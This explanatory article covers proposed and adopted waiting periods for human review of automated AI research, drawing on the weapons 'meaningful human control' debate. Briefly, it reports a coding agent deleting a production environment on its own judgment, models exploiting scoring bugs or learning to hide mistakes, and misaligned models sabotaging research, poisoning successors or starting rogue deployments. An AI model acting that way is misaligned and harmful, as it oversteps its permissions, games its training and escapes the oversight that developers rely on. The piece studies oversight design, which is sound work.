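# Imposed Waiting Periods for Human Review of Automated AI Research

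## The time condition and automated AI research

A waiting period in AI research is a rule that forbids people to use a new result or model for specified purposes until a minimum time has passed. The delay gives someone time to examine the result or model before anything depends on it. Such rules became a serious proposal in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, running code and using tools) were already writing most of the new code at the leading laboratories. The rules are based on the time condition, a requirement from an older argument about weapons: a person controls a decision only if they have enough time to deliberate before it takes effect, and to stop it if necessary.

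### Time in the debate on autonomous weapons

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what might go missing when weapons pick their own targets. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, set out the idea in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. He starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Moyes then proposes four elements of real control:

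- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

He gives no minimum in seconds or hours. The word "meaningful" mostly marks a gap that states still have to fill by negotiation.

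*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which Noel Sharkey wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, uses psychology to explain why time matters so much. It distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning, which is enough for riding a bicycle, from the slow, deliberative reasoning that a diplomatic decision needs. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or pressure for a quick answer easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning. They overlook ambiguity, build a coherent story from whatever evidence is at hand, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests.

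Sharkey concludes with five necessary conditions. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, and take an active mental part in the attack. The commander should also have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the targets, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and its likely incidental and accidental effects. Last, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

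He tests weapons against these conditions using a five-level scale he adapted from research on how people supervise machines. The operator has less time further down the scale, though the decrease is uneven.

| Level | Who does what | Time for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | As much as deliberation needs, plus a quick way to abort |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Enough only if the human weighs each option; a ranked list tempts people to take the top one |
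| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | No fixed limit, since the attack waits for approval |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has restricted time to veto | A short window, after which the attack goes ahead |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks | None |

An operator who is slow, confused or away from the desk only delays the attack at level 3, but in effect approves it at level 4. Sharkey objects that an attack which proceeds unless a human intervenes undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians, and that a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. His example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

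Sharkey also rejects level 3, in which the machine must wait for human approval, but for a reason other than limited time. M. L. Cummings ran an experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight and found that operators who had only to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Requiring approval also doesn't ensure that the human uses the wait to review the decision. An officer who gives each target about twenty seconds, as journalists have reported from Gaza, still fits the definition of level 3. Anyone who applies Sharkey's argument to research should probably keep all five of his conditions, since time is only one of them.

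### Time to deliberate and time to stop

Article 36's element of timeliness combines two requirements, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper by Heather Roff and Moyes for the same Geneva meeting, describes both. A human must start the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Once the technology is running, something must be able to intervene in time. This may be another system or process rather than a person, because some machines work faster than people can follow. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context and the harm that could follow.

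A waiting period gives people time to deliberate, but it does much less to help them stop something once the wait is over and other work has begun to build on it. For example, a commander may have a week to plan a missile strike but no way to recall the missile after launch, while an operator who launches a drone on impulse may still be able to call it back. A laboratory that relies on waiting therefore still needs some way to withdraw a result or shut down a model.

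An officer can also deliberate for too long, because information about a target goes out of date as people and vehicles come and go. A decision is time-critical if delaying it for deliberation removes most of its value or does harm. Many decisions to attack are time-critical, so it is hard to give operators more time simply by ordering them to take it. Roff and Moyes, however, place part of human control well before any attack, in design and development, where there is less pressure. One precedent they cite is the halt that biologists called in the 1970s to research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) because they feared its possible consequences.

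### The path of a research result

In automated research, AI agents choose, run or interpret experiments, or write the code for them, while people supervise. This work covers two different kinds of job, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and collect data.

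In an invented example, an agent suspects that a small language model learns arithmetic better if the hardest training problems come last. Any resulting finding can then spread widely.

1. The agent writes the code, trains the small model with both orderings and compares the scores. A person could decide beforehand whether the experiment should run at all.
2. The agent records a result: putting the hardest problems last adds four points. Nothing depends on the record yet, so a person who checks it now and finds a mistake can throw it out at almost no cost.
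3. Other agents read the record and build on it, perhaps by trying the same ordering on programming problems. A person could decide whether the result is sound enough to share.
4. A researcher or an agent changes the training recipe, meaning the data, settings and sequence of steps for the laboratory's large models. A person could approve or refuse the change before it enters the common code.
5. The laboratory trains a new model on the recipe. Somebody has to commit the computing power, and could withhold it.
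6. The laboratory's own staff and agents start working with the model, including on research. This is internal use, which may begin well before a release or go on without one. A person could decide whether the model is safe to put to work.
7. The laboratory releases the model to the public, or decides against it.

The model now in internal use helps run the next round of experiments, and the process repeats. Recursive self-improvement is this loop of using AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Some writers use the term more strictly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company wrote in June that it had not yet reached that point.

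AI agents have already carried out the early part of the path with very little human involvement. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which a laboratory would want to know before changing a training recipe.

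Errors also become harder to find and fix as research proceeds. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a flaw may be undetectable once it has reached a trained model, and that removing it requires retraining. They add that laboratories use frontier models internally before release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly available. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

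The amount of work a single decision covers also matters. Article 36 worried that the meaning of "an attack" would expand from one engagement to a whole operation, so that one human judgement would cover all of it. A similar problem can arise in research, because Bodkin and colleagues define a research contribution by its purpose and effect. Under their definition, one contribution may consist of hundreds of concurrent agent runs, and whoever approves it makes a single decision about all of them.

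A waiting period could be placed at any of these points, such as between recording a result and reusing it, or between training a model and using it internally. Such a rule fixes calendar time, the number of days the laboratory holds the result or model. It does not fix deliberation time, the number of hours people spend examining it. A thirty-day wait may include two hundred hours of deliberation or none at all.

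If a result goes into use after thirty days unless somebody objects, the arrangement is Sharkey's level 4 with a very long veto window. If the result stays locked until somebody approves it, the arrangement is level 3 with a guaranteed minimum wait. Either version can erode in practice if the laboratory shortens the wait, exempts some of its work, redefines what the rule covers, or approves results that nobody has examined.

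### How far the automation has gone

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures from two rivals. Greg Brockman put the share at OpenAI at 80%, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The companies may well count differently. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

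Who wrote the code is weak evidence of who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides better evidence because it grades research work by the part that AI plays in it. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. On this scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output.

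That is roughly Sharkey's level 3, and Bodkin and colleagues complain that the person approving need not understand the output. Some of the work may already be under less human control than that. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and published a ladder of AI adoption in July. On its third step people manage by exception only, and Cherny put Anthropic there, "pushing toward 4" on the same ladder. Under management by exception the work goes ahead unless a person steps in, as at Sharkey's level 4, although a laboratory can reverse most code changes, unlike air strikes.

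OpenAI gives a similar account of its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June it had used fewer agent-workdays than human ones. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

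None of these figures gives the two quantities that a waiting period most depends on, which are throughput (the number of results automated research produces in a day) and review capacity (the number the available reviewers can examine properly in a day). Throughput has clearly risen, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

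The best outside evidence on pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

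The doubling estimate is therefore uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the rest concerns tasks with clear answers. He also reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to a summary on the website Globaia, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy. People are therefore still involved in the later steps of the path and would be the ones to decide whether to wait.

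Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress in overall capabilities runs, or will soon run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it.

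METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. If the pace of progress has doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much progress as thirty-two did before, and a thirty-day waiting period now delays as much improvement as a sixty-day one once did.

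## The argument that research results can wait

Commanders often lack time to deliberate because targets move and missiles arrive. A laboratory whose agents have just found a better training recipe has neither problem, and could leave the recipe in a file for a month. The argument for waiting periods turns this difference into a rule. It has six premises:

1. People control a decision only if they have time to deliberate before its consequences arrive.
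2. In a military engagement, events outside the operator's control set the deadline.
3. A research result does nothing until someone uses it, and loses little while a laboratory keeps it.
4. Those who run the research can prevent anyone from using a result until people have decided what to do with it.
5. Given more time, people deliberate more and decide better.
6. The rule stays in force.

If all six premises are true, a rule can give a laboratory the kind of control that a missile crew can't have at all. The first premise is the time condition. The second is about weapons, but it matters for research too, because if operators lose their time for some reason other than the enemy, a laboratory may lose its time for the same reason. Particular cases can test the third and fourth. The last two are about how reviewers perform and how institutions behave, and only evidence on those subjects can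 settle them.

### Who sets the deadline in an attack

Air defence fits the second premise best. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems. Several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode to detect and engage a target. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and, if necessary, abort in that time. A commander can't order a longer delay because the missile keeps approaching during it.

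In one of the best-known air defence disasters, however, the deadline depended partly on the captain's judgement. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter heading straight at it and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was in the same strait and analysed the same radar data, held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Fourteen months earlier, the crew of another frigate, USS Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. The US then gave its captains more latitude to shoot. The airliner's speed limited how long either captain could think, but the looser rules and the gunfight probably made the deadline seem shorter on the Vincennes than on the Sides.

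Many attacks have no such deadline. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, distinguish deliberate targeting, which covers military objectives that planners have already identified and can map, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets of opportunity. For mapped objectives, they might accept a machine that selects a target and waits for approval, since people made the real decision at the planning stage. For systems that defend occupied sites and vehicles against rockets, they might accept a veto as the only human control. The second premise is therefore true of intercepting a missile or chasing a truck, but mostly false of bombing a fixed target such as a bridge.

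### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence sources, as The Conversation noted, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to confirm that the person was male. Emelie Andersin's Lieber Institute article on AI decision-support systems, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, adds that this source handled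 dozens of targets a day, and that Lavender was reportedly wrong about one person in ten.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definition, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. The full statement appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

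These accounts may be compatible. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, observes that the military did not explicitly deny the twenty seconds. He suggests it was describing the written procedure, while the officers were describing what people did in the first weeks of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concedes that outsiders can't settle the matter unless the military gives them full access to its systems.

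Elliott also looked at the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses, generously, that ten military lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would allow about seventeen minutes of one lawyer's time per target. In the comments, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that armies don't need a lawyer for every file and that a scholar should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so rockets were the main threat to its forces, and that the targets could hardly all have been active launch sites. He thinks many of them were not urgent by any criterion.

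Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. At twenty seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, which fifty officers working eight-hour days could finish in a month. Some of the urgency was real, because another system reportedly alerted officers when a marked person had gone home, and the chance to strike might not last. But analysts could have checked days earlier whether that person belonged to Hamas. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the shortage of time came much more from the length of the list and the policy on checking it than from the enemy.

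This weakens the contrast between weapons and research. A laboratory has a long list of results to check and sets its own policy on checking, even though no enemy is forcing it to hurry. People may also check less as they grow used to the work. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on interviews with 14 experts and found that operators review the output of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful. A laboratory that removes the deadline therefore still has to make sure that someone uses the extra time to deliberate.

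### Deliberating in advance

Another way to find time for a fast decision is to make most of it beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous systems. She models them on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. She argues that nobody can speed up deliberative reasoning, so it has to happen outside the engagement.

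The commander would first plan with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. Together they would run the system through simulated scenarios at a pace people can follow, slowing the simulation down for a cyber-defence program and speeding it up for an undersea vehicle that drifts idle most of the time. They would use these runs to decide what the system may do, what should trigger each action, and what it must never do. The commander would then sign a directive covering the system's capabilities, the conditions and missions it is fit for, who is responsible for which functions, and the records it must keep. Once out of contact, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and act within those limits.

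Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has worked poorly. She cites extensive evidence that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and it is extremely hard to have a conversation deep enough to cover what may happen. War is about as unpredictable, but she argues that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for.

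Others put less weight on planning. Bode and Watts consider human-machine interaction at the point of use the decisive part of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini find planning-stage control largely unhelpful when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the planners can't know what it will find.

Their objection carries over to research, where agents also look for things nobody has seen yet. A laboratory can't easily approve a discovery in advance, but it can list beforehand the signs that should make the person on duty halt an experiment. Directives are therefore a poor substitute for a waiting period on new results, but they work well alongside one because they cover the emergencies in which waiting would be dangerous.

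### What a result loses while it waits

The third premise is that a result has no effect until someone uses it and loses no value while it waits. Both claims are true of the invented finding that a model learns arithmetic better if the hardest problems come last. If the laboratory leaves that finding in a file for thirty days, no model changes, and the four extra points are probably still available afterward. Results that describe an existing danger, or bear on something about to happen, lose more value during a delay.

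**Withheld cryptographic weaknesses.** In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A training recipe has no effect until someone uses it, but anyone else who worked out the same mathematics could exploit these flaws, whatever the two companies did with their findings.

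The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and moved up the switch of their own systems to newer, unaffected standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But they restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A rule that simply froze "the result" for ninety days would have delayed the urgent warning to defenders as well as publication of the method, which could wait.

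HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, is an easier case. Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers in June 2026 and made it public in late July. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the delay did the public almost no harm.

Secrecy did cause harm in December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing warnings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, it and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet in its own notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged,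 cybersecurity shares soared, and a US official assured people that they didn't need to hoard food. Even security experts struggled to judge how bad the problem was, because the people who knew kept it secret.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Researchers usually keep such flaws quiet while the maintainers prepare a fix, often for up to 90 days, but word of these got out early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers,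 but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

Each day of delay gave the maintainers more time to test a repair until the flaws leaked, after which further delay helped attackers. The leak changed the effect of waiting without changing the flaws, so no fixed number of days could have been right for them. A waiting period for this kind of result needs a clause that ends it if the result leaks.

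Suppose a laboratory is training a large model on hardware that costs $50,000 an hour. At nine on a Friday evening, the model begins to exploit a bug in the software that scores its answers. If the staff leave the run going and confer until nine on Monday morning, they spend $3 million teaching the model to cheat. If the model has access to other systems, it may also do damage there in the meantime. If the person on duty instead saves a copy of the model and stops the run, the staff can confer for as long as they like. They lose some training time, but can use the hardware for another job.

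Only the decision to stop is urgent here, since resuming can wait for a proper investigation. A waiting period should never apply to stopping something, and an advance directive could require the person on duty to stop first and ask afterwards.

A waiting period can prevent a laboratory from using a safety finding before it trains its next model. Suppose an agent discovers on 1 March that a common scoring method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and the laboratory plans to start training its next model with that method on 15 March. Under a thirty-day hold, nobody may act on the finding until 31 March, sixteen days into the run. The laboratory must then start again, try to repair a flaw that may no longer be detectable, or accept the flaw.

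Holding back safety results while capability work continues can raise risk, because the danger from a model depends largely on the gap between what it can do and what its developers know about controlling it. As a crude illustration, suppose capability research widens this gap by one unit a week and safety research narrows it by one unit a week, so the gap stays constant. A four-week hold on safety results alone would widen the gap by four units over the first four weeks, and the gap would stay four units wider for as long as the rule lasted. If the hold also applied to capability results, both would be delayed equally and the gap wouldn't widen.

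Some proposals exempt safety work for this reason, but an exemption assumes that safety results are sound enough to use immediately. If a laboratory had rushed the Claude agents' supervision method into its next training run, for example, it might have relied on something that doesn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In the March example, postponing the training run would be safer than holding back the finding or using it immediately. People could check the finding, and the flawed method would do no harm in the meantime.

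### The chance that someone else finds it first

A laboratory that delays its own result can't stop rivals from finding it. If rivals have a constant chance *r* of finding the same result each day, the chance that they still haven't found it after *D* days is (1 − *r*)^*D*, which is very close to e^(−*rD*) when *r* is small. If *r* is 1/60, rivals take sixty days on average, and the chance that none of them finds the result is about 79% during a fourteen-day wait and about 22% during a ninety-day wait.

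For a dangerous result, the average time a rival has it before the wait ends is also useful. This is *D* − (1 − e^(−*rD*))/*r* days, counting zero when nobody rediscovers it in time.

| Length of wait | No rediscovery if *r* = 1/60 | No rediscovery if *r* = 1/30 | Average days a rival also has the result, *r* = 1/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 79% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 61% | 37% | 6.4 |
| 90 days | 22% | 5% | 43 |

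A ninety-day wait is a little over six times as long as a fourteen-day wait, but it gives rivals almost thirty times as many days with the result. The column for *r* = 1/30 applies if AI lets rivals make discoveries twice as fast.

Nobody knows the rate for any important kind of result. The cryptographic findings suggest it can be high, since Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries separately in recent months. But they didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the dates an outsider would need to estimate the rate. The assumption that the rate is steady is also doubtful. The leading laboratories build models of similar ability at around the same time, so a result that nobody could reach in spring may be within reach of several of them by autumn. A wait that spans the arrival of a new generation of models is therefore riskier than the formula implies.

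The formula gives the probability of rediscovery, but someone also has to decide how much rediscovery matters, which depends on the result. If an attacker rediscovers a software flaw, that is the harm the secrecy was meant to prevent. If a rival rediscovers a training recipe, the first laboratory loses some of its lead. If a rival rediscovers a safety finding, everyone is probably better off.

In their joint statement, the two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to speed up work on defences, but it doesn't justify rushing to publish an attack, and the companies didn't use it that way.

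### Keeping a result out of use

The fourth premise is most plausible for the later steps between result and release, which require someone's permission. Training a large model also takes so much hardware that a researcher would find it hard to do unnoticed.

Agents with broad permissions are harder to hold back, because they may act on a conclusion as soon as they reach it. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, and the service was down for thirteen hours. The agent left no time between its decision and its action for a person to intervene. A waiting period therefore depends on agents being able to record a conclusion without having the power to carry it out.

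Results can also leak, as the PHP case illustrates, and others can infer a result even if everyone keeps it secret. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance of 2 December as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used kind of cryptography, might be broken, although the government had named no algorithm. Whether or not he was right, an adversary could draw the same inference and concentrate on elliptic curves, so a public warning may increase the rate of rediscovery.

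Careful review also makes secrecy harder. If each person who sees a result has an independent 2% chance of letting it slip during the wait, the chance that it stays secret is about 82% with ten reviewers and about 36% with fifty. The 2% figure is invented, but a laboratory that adds reviewers to improve its decisions will also increase the risk of a leak.

The most stubborn difficulty is that people can't unlearn what they have read. A researcher may know that putting the hardest arithmetic problems last gained four points, but not be allowed to use the finding for thirty days. She will probably drop her plans to test the opposite ordering. She may suggest a similar experiment on programming problems, or advise a colleague not to bother with some other idea. None of this changes the training recipe, and she may sincerely believe she is obeying the rule. Agents are easier to keep ignorant,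 at least in principle, because the laboratory can start a new agent without access to the record.

A laboratory could reduce the problem by having one group review held results while another continues the research, though the reviewers would then need enough expertise to work without the researchers' help. Even so, the fourth premise is only partly true. A laboratory can probably keep a held result out of its code, training runs and products, but it has much less control over what its researchers try next.

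### A test for time-critical results

In all of these cases, the same result can be urgent for one purpose and not for another, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular use is time-critical than whether the result is. Anyone who wants to use a result before its waiting period ends could answer these questions in order.

1. **What exactly is the proposed use?** "Tell the maintainers about the flaw" is specific enough to judge. "Release the result" is not.
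2. **What will happen during the wait that this use would change?** The answer should name an event and, if possible, a date, such as the start of a training run. Where the event is rediscovery, it should give an estimate of *r*. A general wish to move faster doesn't count.
3. **Would the delay do harm, or destroy most of the value of the use?** A use that would merely be worth a little less next month can wait.
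4. **Can someone postpone the event instead?** If the laboratory can move the training run at a tolerable cost, it should move the run and let the review go ahead.
5. **What is the narrowest use that would prevent the loss?** Only that use should go ahead early, and everything else should stay on hold.

A use is time-critical if there is a real event, the loss would be serious, and nobody can reasonably postpone the event.

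| Case | Event that matters | Can someone postpone it? | What should happen now | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic weaknesses | An adversary finds the same mathematics | No | Warn defenders and replace the affected cryptography | Publishing the method |
| PHP flaws after the leak | Attackers exploit unrepaired sites | No | Ship the fix | Publishing a detailed account of the attack |
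| Training run going wrong | The model keeps learning to cheat | Yes, by stopping the run | Stop the run and save a copy | Resuming it |
| Safety finding before the next model | Training starts with the flawed method | Usually | Postpone the training run | Adopting the proposed remedy |
| Better training recipe | None | Not applicable | Nothing | Changing the recipe |

The answers involve guesswork, and a researcher who is eager to use a result will tend to guess in favour of urgency. Somebody else should therefore make the decision. The laboratory should also keep the answers on file, so that the next reviewer knows if a team has wrongly claimed five times that an event was about to happen.

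## Waiting periods proposed and adopted for AI research

Until recently, outsiders who tested a new AI model usually did so shortly before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is late because, before release, people inside the company may misuse a powerful model, the model may act against its developers' intentions, and thieves may steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even if nobody is using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that a misaligned model in internal use might, for example, start a rogue deployment within the company or try to poison its successor.

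Between August and November 2026, three proposals and one company policy specified a waiting period, in days, between finishing a model and using it for research. They differ in what they hold back, which uses they forbid, when the wait starts, how long it lasts, what they exempt and who checks.

### The rules and their authors

The AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI may progress, proposed the longest wait. More than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) outlined four options, which they call tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would let a company use a model for AI research and development only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, a figure they describe as their best guess.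 The rule would slow the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It would also delay the point at which the models doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or to align the next model to themselves.

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a shorter wait that an auditor can verify. Her rule applies to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at some stage of its training. The developer computes a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and files it with an auditor. For the next X calendar days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or over very long tasks. The hash lets the auditor confirm later that the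 model in use is the one that went through the waiting period, without keeping a copy of it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period required by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the period much longer. Amodei was looking for a way to distinguish mundane uses, such as writing code to filter data, from a model building its own successor with no human intervention or understanding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

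Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period the same day, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is far shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei had anticipated this criticism, saying that the company may add days over time and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

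| Rule | What it holds | Forbidden use | Clock starts | Length | What stays allowed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month rule | Any newer model | AI research and development | End of training | About 9 months | All other work | Outside auditors |
| Wang's design | Checkpoints of a substantially more capable model | All internal use beyond safety testing | Filing of the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing; one named checkpoint in an emergency | An auditor, overseen by a standards or legislative body |
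| Amodei's proposed law | Significantly more capable frontier models | Improving future frontier models | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first | All other work | A qualified agency |
| Anthropic's experiment | New frontier models | Helping to build their successors | End of training | 14 days | All other work | Anthropic |

OpenAI requires a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which it published after pausing some of its training that autumn. The company has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

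A required review is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wait. A careful reviewer might take a month and a hurried one an afternoon, and both would comply. A laboratory could easily add a minimum wait by holding a model until at least 14 days have passed and a named person has approved it.

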